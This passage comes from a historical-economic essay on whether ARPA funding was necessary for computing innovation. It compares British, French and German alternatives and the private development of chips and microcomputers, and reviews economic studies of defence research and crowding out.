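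The method is ingenious, but it does not establish that the discoveries were independent. One of the study's examples is the structure of DNA, where papers by James Watson and Francis Crick and by Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling both displaced an incorrect model. But Watson and Crick had seen some of Franklin's results. The study also counts papers, and writing a paper about a network costs much less than building one.

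A little arithmetic shows when a funder matters. Suppose that, on average, m groups would reach a result within ten years, and that they work independently. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − e^(−m)

If a funder who supports half the groups withdraws, m halves. When m falls from 6 to 3, the chance of success drops only from 99.8 to 95 per cent, but when it falls from 2 to 1, the chance drops from 86 to 63 per cent. The funder is nearly dispensable in a crowded field but not in a sparse one. Merton used a similar model, but Li and colleagues found that it fits badly because a few results have far more discoverers than it predicts. An average for the whole of science is therefore a poor guide to how crowded computer networking was in 1965.

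### Packet switching at a British government laboratory

In 1965 Donald Davies of the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), a British government laboratory, toured American time-sharing projects, including MIT's Project MAC, which ARPA funded. That November he invited people from Project MAC to a two-day seminar at NPL, where several of them complained that a user could hold a telephone line for an hour while sending hardly any data. In the Computer History Museum's *Interview of Donald Davies* (2010), recorded in 1988, he remembered going home during the seminar and working out that a network should carry short messages instead of holding a line open. He had a first paper ready about a week later.

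Telegraph companies already stored messages at each switching centre and sent them on, but this took minutes or hours, far too long for somebody waiting at a terminal. Davies calculated that short messages and fast lines would solve this problem. A line carrying 1.5 million bits a second delivers a 1,000-bit packet in less than a thousandth of a second. If five switches in a row must each receive the whole packet before passing it on, they add only about three thousandths of a second.

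Davies did not know that Baran had already designed such a network for the US Air Force until after he gave a public lecture in March 1966. Roger Scantlebury, a member of Davies's team, confirmed in Peter's *On packet switching*, an exchange of emails from 2009, that a colleague in the Ministry of Defence gave them Baran's paper in 1966. Baran had wanted a network that could carry speech after a nuclear attack, while Davies wanted an economical one for computers. They arrived at almost the same design despite these different aims, which is good evidence that the idea was within reach.

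Davies's invention of packet switching is weaker evidence about ARPA. He worked independently of Baran, but he took up the problem of connecting terminals to distant computers after seeing time-sharing systems and talking to people whom ARPA paid. He would probably have met the problem elsewhere before long. Campbell-Kelly (1988), in *Data Communications at the National Physical Laboratory (1965-1975)*, points out that it affected businesses more than universities. Airlines and banks were starting to connect hundreds of terminals to central computers, and only the largest companies could afford private networks.

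Davies then had trouble getting a network built. Engineers at the Post Office, which ran Britain's telephones, liked the idea and made up about half of the 120 people at his lecture, although he had worried that the Post Office would tell him to stop. But he had no authority to build a national network and, as he put it, "nothing like ARPA" to supply a community of users. In July 1967 he asked his laboratory for £200,000, about a twentieth of what ARPA spent on the ARPANET, to build a network for NPL's own site. It began working in 1970, after the British company Plessey had cancelled the computer Davies planned to use. By 1975 it served about 200 terminals, with shared file storage, word processing and a form of electronic mail.

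The Post Office was slower. Davies thought that its commercial managers could always show that telephones made more money than data. The Post Office opened an experimental service with three switching centres in 1977 and a full commercial one in 1981, which used a system from Telenet, the company that had grown out of the ARPANET. In 1968 Stanley Gill, a computing professor in London, had written two private forecasts for British data networks, one optimistic and one "along familiar lines". In the second, the Post Office ended up buying American equipment.

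NPL's work also influenced the ARPANET. Scantlebury described NPL's design at an American conference in October 1967, and Vint Cerf wrote in the same emails that NPL persuaded Lawrence Roberts to give the ARPANET lines carrying 50,000 bits a second instead of the 2,400 he had planned. ARPA thus benefited from research that British taxpayers had paid for. British researchers had the idea four years before the ARPANET opened, but Britain's public service began six years after Telenet's. ARPA's advantage was that it had the money to build a national network and could make its contractors join.

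### France's two networks

A French state computing institute built a research network, CYCLADES, in the early 1970s. Its leader, Louis Pouzin, had worked on time-sharing at MIT and knew about the ARPANET, so CYCLADES was not an independent invention. Unlike the ARPANET, it handled each packet separately and left the computers at either end to put the packets in order. Davies also favoured this approach, and TCP/IP later used it.

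The French telephone authority preferred a network that set up a path for each exchange of data, much like a telephone call. Davies recalled that Pouzin and the authority fought for years, until the authority got Pouzin's team dissolved and hired him. In 1978 the authority opened its own public network, Transpac, which followed X.25, the rules that Roberts and French engineers had done the most to draw up. Davies said that the authority set prices very low to attract customers and that the government made banks use the service.

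Transpac also carried the traffic from Minitel, a small screen and keyboard that people connected to their telephone lines. Davies remembered that there was so much of this traffic that Transpac broke down and had to turn some customers away. Millions of French households could look up telephone numbers, book trains and send messages years before they had heard of the Web. Minitel is therefore the best evidence that ordinary people could have had online services without the ARPANET's successor. But a state monopoly ran it and decided how services could reach the public, so it is very weak evidence of what private companies would have done.

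### Who bought Telefunken's rolling ball

The German electronics company Telefunken developed a mouse, but its earlier work on pointing devices was for a government customer. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Rainer Mallebrein* (2018), Mallebrein, who designed the mouse, explains that in 1963 his department began work on displays for West Germany's air traffic control office. Controllers needed a way to mark an aircraft on the screen. The engineers tried a curtain of ultrasound that detected a pointing finger, and then a light pen, but both tired the user's arm. They settled on a ball set into the desk, a device American controllers already used.

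Mallebrein was also developing a smaller terminal for universities and scientific laboratories, which would not want to cut holes in their desks. He turned the ball over so that it rolled on the desktop inside a round housing, and two sensors measured its movement. He remembered having the idea around the end of 1966. Engelbart's group had built its mouse in 1964, but according to the hobbyist site e-basteln, Engelbart did not publish a journal article about it until March 1967. Mallebrein may well not have known about the mouse, though he attended American conferences on displays and was inconsistent about dates. The earliest firm date for the rolling ball is October 1968, when a company journal printed a picture of it, two months before Engelbart's demonstration.

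Telefunken's funding for the device was only partly private. The museum-digital catalogue entry *Rollkugelmaus* says that Telefunken made it under the air traffic control contract, although the controllers never used it. Mallebrein describes it as part of a separate commercial product, but he also says that a colleague described the device in the final report on a government computer subsidy.

Most of the customers were public bodies too. The rolling ball was an accessory for the TR 440, a large computer that Telefunken installed mainly at universities. Mallebrein counts fewer than 50 installations, while museum-digital's *Bedientableau einer Telefunken TR 440* gives 56. Die Zeit's *Ein deutscher Großrechner* (1996) lists universities, the army, the post office and the tax administration among the buyers of the previous model. Telefunken made only 46 rolling balls. The patent office refused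 Mallebrein a patent because the mechanism was not new enough. He first heard the word "mouse" for such a device in 1984, when he saw a Macintosh at a trade fair.

Telefunken's mouse is strong evidence that somebody would have invented the device anyway. An engineer who had a screen, a tracking ball and a customer who disliked fixed equipment needed only one more step to reach the mouse. But Telefunken did not develop anything like NLS or the Alto, and Mallebrein later admitted that he and his colleagues had underestimated how widely people would use the mouse.

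### Hypertext without a grant

Ted Nelson had much less outside support. He began planning a system of linked documents in 1960, as a graduate student at Harvard, and coined the word "hypertext" in 1965. Like Engelbart, he had read Vannevar Bush's 1945 essay, but he did not need Engelbart or ARPA for the idea. He worked on his system, Xanadu, for decades with little money. The software company Autodesk backed it in 1988 and gave up four years later without a product to sell.

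Other companies did better with hypertext. In 1987 Apple began giving Macintosh buyers HyperCard, a program for making linked screens of text and pictures, and many people used it. But HyperCard needed a graphical interface and did not connect documents on different computers. Tim Berners-Lee created the Web, the hypertext system that spread around the world, at CERN, a physics laboratory funded by European governments. Nelson's difficulties may have been due more to Xanadu being extremely ambitious than to private funding.

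### Microcomputers and the chips they needed

The microcomputer, a small computer built around a single processor chip, is the strongest case for private industry. ARPA had put most of its money into large shared machines. Companies developed the microcomputer to sell chips, calculators and kits, and millions of people bought microcomputers.

Texas Instruments and Fairchild Semiconductor each developed the integrated circuit without needing ARPA. An integrated circuit puts many electronic components and their connections on one piece of silicon. Before that, manufacturers had to wire transistors together one by one, which made complicated machines very expensive. History of Computer Communications' *The Integrated Circuit* describes how Jack Kilby had the idea within two months of joining Texas Instruments in 1958 and built a working circuit by hand that September. Robert Noyce, at the new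 company Fairchild, reached the same idea and also worked out how to manufacture such circuits. Both companies applied for patents in 1959. *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* lists Kilby and Noyce's invention alongside the light bulb and the jet engine.

The usual reply is that the government bought nearly all the early chips. FedTech's *How Government Helped Spur Microchip Industry* (2018) traces large-scale production to two decisions. In 1962 NASA announced that its prototype Apollo guidance computer would use Fairchild's circuits, and the Air Force soon chose integrated circuits for its Minuteman II missile's guidance system. Fairchild shipped about 100,000 circuits for Apollo alone in 1964. The table gives the sales figures from *History of Computer Communications*, and its last column shows the amount left for other buyers.

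| Year | Total sales ($ million) | Sales to the federal government ($ million) | Government's share | Sales to everyone else ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 4 | 100% | 0 |
| 1963 | 16 | 15 | 94% | 1 |
| 1964 | 41 | 35 | 85% | 6 |
| 1965 | 79 | 57 | 72% | 22 |
| 1966 | 148 | 78 | 53% | 70 |
| 1967 | 228 | 98 | 43% | 130 |
| 1968 | 312 | 115 | 37% | 197 |

FedTech also repeats a documentary's claim that NASA alone was buying 60 per cent of American integrated circuits by the mid-1960s. That is hard to reconcile with the table unless the Air Force bought very few or the 60 per cent is a share of circuits instead of dollars. But the government clearly dominated the market until about 1966. From 1962 to 1965 it accounted for $111 million of the industry's $140 million in revenue from integrated circuits.

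Buying on this scale could lower prices because manufacturers learned from practice. A factory makes many circuits on one slice of silicon, and at first most of them do not work. Suppose a slice costs $200 to process and holds 100 circuits. If five work, each working circuit costs $40. If the factory improves until fifty work, each costs $4. The factory can find its mistakes only by making a lot of circuits, and somebody has to pay for them while most still fail.

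Economists often represent this with a learning curve, in which the cost falls by a fixed percentage every time the total number produced doubles. If the fall is 25 per cent, a $40 circuit costs

$40 × 0.75^4, or about $12.70

after four doublings. A computer maker willing to pay no more than $15 will buy nothing until somebody else has paid for most of that learning. NASA and the Air Force were willing to, because weight and reliability mattered more to them than price. These figures are invented, but History of Computer Communications reports that costs did fall steeply as the government bought in volume. It adds that people in the industry were still arguing in 1963 about whether integrated circuits were the right solution at all.

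Private companies could have paid for some of the learning by selling below cost and making up the loss later. Competition was already pushing prices down in May 1964, when the trade magazine Electronics (1964) asked in a headline whether a price war had begun. That same year Scientific Data Systems shipped the first computer to use integrated circuits. IBM did not ship one until 1969. Without Apollo and Minuteman, companies like Scientific Data Systems would probably still have created a civilian market, but a few years later.

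The parts that NASA and the Air Force bought for spacecraft and missiles weaken the broader claim that private industry produced the microcomputer without government help. They don't support the case for ARPA, because both would have bought the parts even if ARPA had never funded a computer.

### From a calculator order to the Apple II

In 1969 Busicom, a Japanese calculator maker, asked Intel, a new company that Noyce had founded with Gordon Moore, to design a set of special chips for its machines. Intel engineer Ted Hoff thought designing so many different chips would take too long, and proposed a general processor that could do the work of several by following a program. Intel obtained the right to sell the design to other customers and launched it in 1971 as the 4004, the first microprocessor on general sale.

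Many other engineers were working on similar chips, most of them for private customers. Texas Instruments was close behind Intel and announced a single-chip calculator that same year. By 1970 an American contractor had also designed a set of processor chips for the Navy's F-14 fighter, but the design stayed secret for decades, so it is very unlikely to have helped Intel.

Mallebrein's later career shows how widely engineers saw the potential of desktop computers. Between 1973 and 1975 he planned a programmable desktop terminal around Intel's 8008 processor. His employer, by then AEG-Telefunken, moved his department to another city to save money, and most of his engineers resigned. In 1977 he went to the United States to find a similar machine to resell, listed about five suitable companies, and chose Ontel, a tiny firm on Long Island. AEG-Telefunken sold more than 1,200 of Ontel's desktop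 computers in Germany, to customers including law offices and the Red Cross. Orders stopped coming in after IBM released its personal computer in 1981 at about a quarter of the price. Since Mallebrein could find about five possible suppliers in 1977, desktop computers for business did not depend on any single company either.

Hobbyists started a second market. In January 1975 Popular Electronics put the Altair 8800 on its cover. MITS, a struggling calculator company in New Mexico, sold the Altair as a kit for under $400. It had Intel's 8080 processor and 256 bytes of memory, and its owner entered programs by flipping switches. Thousands of people ordered one anyway. Enthusiasts formed clubs to exchange parts and programs. One of these, the Homebrew Computer Club, first met in a garage in Menlo Park in March 1975. Steve Wozniak showed his designs there, and in 1977 he and Steve Jobs began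 selling the Apple II, a finished machine with a keyboard and colour graphics. Mike Markkula, a former Intel manager, supplied much of the money.

Public money played a small part even here. Bill Gates and Paul Allen wrote the Altair's version of BASIC on a Harvard computer that the Defense Department had paid for, and Dartmouth had developed the original language with NSF support. Gates and Allen could have rented time on a commercial machine, so this is weak evidence that the Altair needed the government, though it is a better answer to Gates's 1998 remark about government involvement.

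### How far these machines would have gone

The Apple II and IBM's first personal computer were useful without a graphical interface. People typed commands to run word processors and, from 1979, spreadsheets. Companies had sold millions of such computers by the time the Macintosh appeared in 1984. Without ARPA, cheap personal computers would therefore very probably still have appeared by about 1980, or a few years later if the government had not bought the early chips either.

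The graphical interface, by contrast, required an idea of what to put on the screen as well as cheaper hardware. Memory was one obstacle, since the Alto's screen alone took 61,000 bytes and a fully expanded Apple II normally had 48,000. Falling prices were removing that obstacle for everyone, and the Macintosh used a smaller picture that needed only about 22,000 bytes. But the idea was still unfamiliar to some Apple II users in the 1980s. The owner of the site e-basteln, who was given a discarded Telefunken rolling ball in that decade, tried to connect it to his Apple II. He writes that he and his friends knew about joysticks and games but "had no idea of 'desktops' with 'windows'".

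Games and drawing programs would probably have led companies to menus and pointing devices in time. PARC's unusually experienced researchers had spent years developing overlapping windows and page-like editing, and a company starting from the Apple II would have had to repeat much of that work, which might well have taken until the early 1990s. Most users would have lost less than this delay suggests, because by Fong's account Microsoft did not have a fully functional version of Windows until 1990.

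### The alternatives side by side

Public bodies other than ARPA paid for most of the alternatives in networking, and they also supported Telefunken's rolling ball. These cases are evidence against the claim that ARPA was necessary, since the British and French governments could still have funded research without it. They do not show that private laboratories would have been enough, because a world without public research money would also lack NPL, CYCLADES and Minitel. The microcomputer is the strongest example of an invention that did not depend on such money, though the government was the first large customer even for its chips.

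| Case | Independent of ARPA's projects? | Who paid | Did many people use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPL's packet switching | The solution was, but Davies met the problem through time-sharing | British government | Only at NPL; the public service of 1981 used American technology |
| CYCLADES | No; Pouzin knew the American work | French government | No, it was a research network |
| Transpac and Minitel | Partly; Roberts helped to write X.25 | French telephone authority | Yes, across France |
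| Telefunken's rolling ball | Probably | Telefunken, with government contracts or subsidies | No; Telefunken made 46 |
| Nelson's hypertext | Yes | Nelson, and later Autodesk | No |
| Integrated circuit | Yes | Texas Instruments and Fairchild, with NASA and the Air Force as early customers | Yes |
| Intel's microprocessor | Yes | Intel and Busicom | Yes |
| Altair and Apple II | Largely | MITS, Apple and private investors | Yes, with typed commands |

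## Using economists' measurements of defence money and private research

The cases so far all concern technologies that somebody built, and the economist Peter Klein objects that such cases leave out what the same people and money would have produced if the government had not used them. In Mises Daily's *Government Did Invent the Internet, But the Market Made It Glorious*, he says that the Internet's design and construction relied almost exclusively on government money, which is more than most of ARPA's critics concede. But he argues that people who admire the Internet will never see the technologies that nobody developed because the Defense Department took the resources and gave them to "Stanford engineers".

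Klein calls this the fallacy of the broken window. In the story, a boy breaks a shopkeeper's window, and the neighbours say that at least the glazier will get some work. They forget that the shopkeeper would otherwise have spent the money on something else, such as shoes, so the shoemaker loses what the glazier gains. Klein also thinks the Internet's designers, who did not have to please customers, left it without a way to charge for each packet or to put urgent ones first. He expects a commercial network would have had prices, though he admits we can only guess.

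The objection is sound, but it does not establish how large the loss was. IPTO's $15 million in 1965 would not have bought much elsewhere in the economy. Its researchers were much scarcer than its money, and some of them might have done valuable work for companies. Economists can test whether government funding draws researchers away from companies, because that implies private research shrinks when government research grows.

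### Crowding in and crowding out

Economists call this shrinkage crowding out. Suppose a country has 1,000 engineers who can design computers, with 600 working for companies and 400 on government projects. The government then pays for another 100 posts. If nobody can train new engineers quickly, the extra 100 have to come from companies, and salaries rise as employers compete for them. Companies end up with 500 engineers, and the country has no more research than before.

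The loss may not show up in spending figures. If salaries in this example rise to $24,000, companies still spend $12 million a year on engineers, although their research has shrunk by a sixth. A careful study therefore has to count researchers as well as money.

Public money can also increase private research. A company that equips a laboratory or trains staff on a government contract can reuse the equipment and skills in its own projects, as BBN did when it turned its ARPANET work into Telenet. Other companies may learn from the results. A contract can also let a small company start risky research when it would find it hard to borrow the money.

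A correlation between public and private research spending cannot show whether public money encourages or displaces private research, because governments choose what to fund. If they favour promising industries, both kinds of spending rise together even when neither affects the other. Cheaper transistors, for example, gave both ARPA and IBM a reason to spend more on computers in the 1960s. If governments instead help struggling industries, public money rises while private money falls, which looks like crowding out. Economists therefore look for changes in public funding that were unrelated to an industry's prospects. Defence budgets are useful for this because they often change in response to wars, elections and treaties.

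### What companies spend when defence research grows

Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, applied this approach to two datasets. One covers 26 industries in 26 developed countries from 1987 to 2009. The other covers more than 12,000 French firms from 1980 to 2015.

The economists predicted each industry's defence money from the country's total defence research budget and the industry's usual share of it. They did not use the amount each industry actually received, because a government might direct a contract to a company for economic reasons. Suppose aircraft makers normally get 40 per cent of defence research money and textile makers 1 per cent. If the total rises by $1 billion after a terrorist attack, the predicted increase is $400 million for aircraft and $10 million for textiles. If private research then grows faster in aircraft than in textiles,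 the industries' own prospects are an unlikely explanation, since those prospects did not cause the attack.

Across the industries, 10 per cent more government-funded research led to 5 or 6 per cent more privately funded research the following year. This is good evidence against crowding out, though the size of the effect is uncertain. Moretti and colleagues prefer an estimate of 5.2 per cent, with a margin of error from about 1 to 9 per cent. For individual French firms, the estimate was 1.2 per cent, with a margin of error that just includes zero. The French result still amounts to about 85 cents of extra private research for each extra public euro, because the firms spent much more of their own money than the government gave them.

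The most obvious alternative explanation is that companies did more research because they expected to sell more weapons. Moretti and his colleagues tested this with non-research military spending, and found that neither purchases nor pay predicted private research. They also found that employment of researchers rose more than their pay, which suggests that the extra money paid for additional research. But that result comes mostly from simple correlations, because the better method gave estimates too imprecise to use for most of the data.

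Moretti and his colleagues define government-funded research as only the research that companies carry out, which is the main difficulty in applying their work to the dispute about ARPA. IPTO gave most of its money to universities, and SRI was a non-profit institute. When the economists added public money for universities and government laboratories to their calculations, it had no significant effect on companies' research a year later. But a year is a very short time for university research to reach industry. Xerox opened PARC eight years after IPTO began work. The finding is therefore a better guide to ARPA's contracts with BBN than to its grants to MIT.

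According to the study, government-funded research in one country also increased private research in the same industry abroad. The effect was largest between countries whose companies patented similar technologies. This weakens the evidence from foreign inventors a little more, because a German or Japanese company could benefit from American public money without receiving any.

### Why the percentages cannot be run backwards

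In an industry with $100 million of public research and $50 million of private research, a 10 per cent increase in public money is $10 million. If private research then rises by 5 or 6 per cent, companies add $2.5 million to $3 million, or 25 to 30 cents for each extra public dollar. In an industry with the proportions reversed, the same percentage increases are $5 million of public money and $5 million to $6 million of private money. That is $1 to $1.20 for each extra public dollar, four times as much as in the first industry.

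The same percentages may not reliably show what would happen if the government spent nothing. The table applies them to that case for the first industry, assuming that private research changes by 5 per cent for every 10 per cent change in public research. The straight-line rule subtracts the same number of dollars for each further cut of equal size. The proportional rule, which is closer to the equations economists usually estimate, multiplies the original amount of private research by the square root of the share of public money that remains.

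| Cut in public research | Private research left, straight-line rule ($ million) | Private research left, proportional rule ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47.5 | 47.4 |
| 50% | 37.5 | 35.4 |
| 90% | 27.5 | 15.8 |
| 100% | 25.0 | 0 |

The two rules give matching predictions for small cuts, where there is plenty of evidence, but completely different ones for the removal of all public money, which is the case that matters to this dispute. The proportional rule implies that companies would then do no research at all, which is absurd. The straight-line rule gives a more reasonable answer, but only because it assumes that the first dollar of public money has exactly the same effect as the last. The data can't show which rule is right, because they cover ordinary rises and falls in budgets, not a country that never paid for research.

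Moretti and his colleagues do a calculation of this kind themselves. In 2002 the US government paid for $4.3 billion of research in aerospace companies, about 70 per cent of it for defence, and the companies paid for $5.3 billion. The economists use the straight-line rule to estimate that the defence money was responsible for $1.9 billion of the private research. The proportional rule would give about $2.5 billion. They also estimate that American companies as a whole spend $85 billion more on research than they would without government-funded defence research. That figure is best read as an illustration of scale.

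An average cannot be applied to a single laboratory either. Private research rises by an average of 5 per cent whether ten companies each add 5 per cent or one adds 50 per cent and the other nine add nothing. ARPA's projects varied at least this much. Project Genie gave SDS a computer to sell and Tymshare a business, while Engelbart's laboratory is not known to have attracted any company money for its research in more than a decade of public support.

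### What the economy gained

Companies could spend more on research without producing anything useful, so other economists have looked at productivity, which is how much businesses produce from a given amount of labour and equipment. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2026), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, studied the research budgets of the Department of Defense, the Department of Energy, NASA, the NIH and the NSF. They read budget documents, congressional reports and newspapers to find out why Congress had made each large change to these budgets between 1947 and 2019.

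Fieldhouse and Mertens found 257 such changes. They left out 46 that Congress made in response to a recession, inflation or an energy shock, because those events could have affected productivity directly. The remaining changes had longer-term aims, such as putting a man on the moon or closing a supposed missile gap. The economists then followed the American economy for 15 years after each of these changes, allowing for earlier trends in productivity, company research and share prices.

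Productivity hardly changed for several years after an increase in civilian research budgets, and then rose slowly. An increase large enough to add 1 per cent to the government's stock of research left productivity about 0.2 per cent higher after 15 years. Part of this rise probably came from the roads, schools and universities that states also built in those years. Fieldhouse and Mertens allow for these and estimate that 1 per cent more government research adds about 0.11 per cent to what businesses produce.

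That looks tiny, but the stock of government research is small too, averaging about 6.6 per cent of national output. A rough version of their calculation divides one figure by the other:

0.11 ÷ 0.066 ≈ 1.67

On average, then, an extra dollar of research added about $1.67 to output every year, a return of 167 per cent. The economists' own estimates for civilian research range from 140 to 210 per cent, and they attribute a fifth of the growth in business productivity since the Second World War to government research. These very high estimates depend on a single country's history and on forecasts over many years, for which the economists acknowledge that the usual margins of error can be too narrow.

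Fieldhouse and Mertens's results for defence research were inconclusive. They found little sign of a lasting rise in productivity within 15 years, and their estimates of the return varied greatly with the method. The margins of error are wide enough to include both a large return and none.

Most of the extra civilian money in the study went to NASA, followed by the NIH, so its high return is only weak evidence that the government should have given IPTO's money to the NSF. It is even weaker evidence that the NSF would have chosen the same projects as Licklider and Taylor.

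### Wartime contracts, recent cuts and government customers

Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat studied the effects of research funding over a period much longer than 15 years. During the Second World War, Vannevar Bush ran the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which paid companies and universities for research in fields including weapons, optics, chemistry and medicine. Axios' *The long-term gains of Big Science* (2020) reports that Gross and Sampat collected records of more than 2,200 of its contracts, worth $7.4 billion in today's money. They compared these with patents, publications and employment in each American county. In the 2023 version of their study, they concluded that the contracts had fuelled the growth of local clusters of technology companies after the war and spurred long-term innovation.

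This supports the idea that a burst of military research can have effects long after the money stops. It is weaker evidence about the country as a whole, because a county can grow by attracting engineers who would otherwise have worked elsewhere, which Klein would count as an unseen loss to their old employers.

In *The Color of Money*, Babina, He and colleagues (2020) studied what happens when federal money shrinks. They linked grant records from 22 universities to patents and to tax records of what people earned and where. In slides titled *Cutting the Innovation Engine*, after the version of the study published in 2023, Perlman explains that they looked for large, temporary cuts in narrow federal programmes. Such a cut affects researchers who already depended on the programme but not others at the same university, so the unaffected researchers show roughly what the affected ones would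 have done without the cut.

Private funding rose after the cuts, as ARPA's critics would expect, but replaced only part of the loss. The affected researchers published less and started fewer high-technology companies. However, the cuts were narrow and brief, and they hit established subjects in which companies already had an interest. In 1963 computer science barely existed, so a researcher without IPTO's support would have had fewer companies to ask for money. But if companies had known that ARPA would never enter the field, they would have had years to set up their own laboratories.

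Perlman's slides also use Google as an example, because a $4.5 million grant to Stanford from the NSF, NASA and DARPA supported its founders' work on ranking web pages. Like Fong's history of the Alto, this example shows who funded the work but not what difference the funding made.

*Guaranteed Markets and Corporate Scientific Research* (Belenzon and Cioaca, 2021) examines how the government can also influence private research by buying things. A company that can count on a government customer has a reason to pay for research that would otherwise be too risky. The government spends much more on purchases than on research funding. In 2015 the US government awarded businesses $440 billion in purchasing contracts, of which $39 billion was for research and development, and only $4 billion in grants.

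Hughes Research Laboratories, a military contractor, demonstrated a laser in 1960, for example, but commercial markets took many years to develop. According to the historian Joan Bromberg, the Department of Defense still accounted for 63 per cent of laser purchases in 1969. When military orders grew more slowly in the early 1970s, companies turned their research towards civilian uses that promised a quick return. Early integrated circuits also depended on government buyers. But IPTO was never a customer on this scale, so evidence about purchasing supports claims about the Pentagon and NASA more than claims about ARPA.

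### The military's retreat from the universities

The closest thing to an experiment on ARPA's kind of funding began around 1970, when the military withdrew much of its money from universities. For 25 years after World War II, the Department of Defense had been the largest supporter of university research in the physical sciences and engineering. By the late 1960s, students who opposed the Vietnam War were attacking universities' ties to the military. Science for the People's *Resurgent Militarism in Academia* quotes George Gamota, a research director at the Pentagon, who later described the relationship as "strong and healthy up through the early sixties".

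Congress then passed the Mansfield Amendment as part of the military spending act for 1970. It barred the Department of Defense from paying for research without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function". The amendment did not stay in force for long, but John Holmfeld, who worked for the science committee of the House of Representatives, wrote in *Dilemmas Down Road* that it went on inhibiting the department's basic research.

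It is less clear how much the wording of Mansfield's test mattered. Glantz and Albers (1974), in *Department of Defense R&D in the University*, argued that the department already designed its research programmes to meet the military needs it foresaw. If this was right, much of the work could have passed the test with a better explanation of its military purpose. Congress also cut the military's research budget, which limited funding however well projects were justified.

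Gross, Sampat and Zhang (2026) found in *Retreating from Science* that defence funding for university research fell by nearly two-thirds by the mid-1970s and never fully recovered. An extract in Good Science Project's *Moonshots, the Impact of Science Cuts, the Genesis Mission, and more* puts the fall from the late-1960s peak at nearly 70 per cent after inflation, and calls it perhaps the largest contraction of science funding in American history.

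The study combines about a dozen sets of records, mostly from 1960 to 1990. The most important is the NSF's national register of scientists, which identifies the university scientists who had defence money in 1970, just before the cuts. Gross and his colleagues used it to estimate how much each university and field depended on military funding, then compared what happened to the more and less dependent ones.

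To illustrate the comparison with invented figures, suppose one department got 60 per cent of its research money from the military in 1970 and another got 10 per cent. A 70 per cent cut in military funding costs the first department 42 per cent of its research budget and the second 7 per cent. Both face the same recession and the same shortage of academic jobs. If the first then publishes 30 per cent fewer papers and the second 12 per cent fewer, the recession can account for the 12 per cent fall common to both, and the remaining 18 points are an estimate of the larger cut's effect.

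Universities and fields that had relied on military funding published fewer papers and trained fewer doctoral students after 1970. The United States also lost some of its lead over other countries in those fields. Scientists who had defence money early in their careers were more likely than their peers to leave universities, and many went to industry. Some became more likely to patent. But across the country, science-based innovation appears to have declined in the technologies closest to the lost research.

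This is close to a direct test of the argument Morriss makes about networks and Klein makes about technology in general. If military money had been keeping scientists from more productive private work, releasing them should have led to more innovation in the same technologies. The scientists moved, and some invented more, but total innovation seems to have fallen. Companies evidently gained some good people but lost more from the decline in university research and training.

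In the areas of technology most exposed to the cuts, science-linked patents for defence rose at first and then went into a long decline, so someone who judged the cuts after five years might have concluded that they had been good for innovation. The most likely explanation for this pattern is that companies benefited quickly from scientists who had already trained at public expense, and only later had too few new ones.

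American science had other problems at the same time. Physics Today's *The last crisis of US physics* (2026) describes extraordinary cuts to civilian as well as military science under President Nixon, and a slump in physics that lasted 15 years. NASA's budget fell after the moon landings. The historian Alma Steingart told Columbia Magazine that a weak economy reduced science funding in the 1970s, and that people felt universities were producing more PhDs than the economy could absorb. Comparing departments that depended more on military money with those that depended less controls well for a general recession, but less well for the end of the space race, which probably hurt many of the same physicists and engineers who had relied on the military.

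Patents are also an imperfect measure of innovation. Economists usually count a patent as linked to science if it cites scientific papers. When universities publish fewer papers, inventors have fewer to cite, so the number of science-linked patents can fall by more than the number of inventions. In computing, a patent count would miss much of the innovation, because few people patented software in the 1970s and TCP/IP was a set of published rules.

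### Whether computing suffered the same cuts

Computing was one of the subjects at risk. A National Research Council committee, quoted by the National Academies, observed in 1995 that the Department of Defense had historically supplied most of the federal money for university research and training in computer science. But the main findings of Gross and his colleagues cover all the subjects the military supported, and physics and engineering were far larger than computer science in 1970.

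Funding across all these subjects fell by two-thirds, but IPTO's budget may have fallen by a different amount, or not at all. IPTO kept funding large projects throughout the cuts, including the ARPANET and the design of TCP/IP, and the Department of Defense remained the largest federal supporter of computer science long afterwards. Computing probably escaped the worst of the cuts, perhaps because IPTO could show a military use for networks more easily than a physicist could for particle theory.

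Whether computing lost most of its defence money affects how to interpret PARC, which was hiring people from ARPA's projects in these years. If it did, PARC would be an example of a private laboratory taking over when the government left. The known history better fits the view that IPTO's money held up and Xerox was competing successfully with ARPA for researchers, so PARC probably did not replace lost public money.

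Taking money away in 1970 is also different from never having provided it. By then, the military had paid for laboratories, computers and a generation of doctoral students, which all remained useful after the contracts ended. That would make the measured losses smaller than if the military had never funded research. But a sudden cut also wastes half-finished work and pushes people out of careers they had planned, which would not happen if the money had never existed. Nobody knows which effect is larger.

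### Why the results for defence differ

The studies of defence research measure different things over different periods, so their results may not conflict as much as they seem to. One finds a clear benefit, another finds nothing definite and a third finds losses when funding is withdrawn.

| Study | Defence-funded research it covers | What it measures | How soon | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moretti and colleagues | Research inside companies | Companies' own research spending | One year | Rises with defence money |
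| Fieldhouse and Mertens | All kinds, much of it late-stage development | Productivity of American businesses | Up to 15 years | Too uncertain to tell |
| Gross and colleagues | Research at universities | Papers, doctorates, careers and patents | Up to about 20 years | Mostly falls after cuts |

Like Moretti and his colleagues, Fieldhouse and Mertens found that companies spent more on research after defence budgets increased, but they also found that this rise in company spending later reversed. Moretti and his colleagues looked one year ahead, so they would have seen only the rise.

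The effect on productivity may also be real but too small for Fieldhouse and Mertens to detect. American defence research grew by a third after the attacks of September 2001. Moretti and his colleagues estimate that this raised annual productivity growth by 0.005 percentage points. Even if that effect lasted 15 years, productivity would end up less than 0.1 per cent higher, which would be very hard to distinguish from the economy's ordinary ups and downs.

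The delay before research pays off is another possible reason. *Matt Clancy on Science and the Returns to R&D* (Gerard, 2026) summarises a lecture in which the economist said that developing new technology pays off almost immediately, while basic research takes about 20 years to have its greatest effect. IPTO's history fits that pattern. The Macintosh came out 22 years after the office opened, and the commercial Internet arrived about 21 years after the detailed design of TCP/IP. A study that follows the economy for 15 years would miss most of the benefit of both.

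The kind of research also matters. Fieldhouse and Mertens point out that much military research is secret, and that extra defence money goes mostly to development and to companies. Extra civilian money goes more to basic research and to universities, where other people can learn from the results. IPTO's budget counts as defence spending, but its open university research resembled the high-return civilian research.

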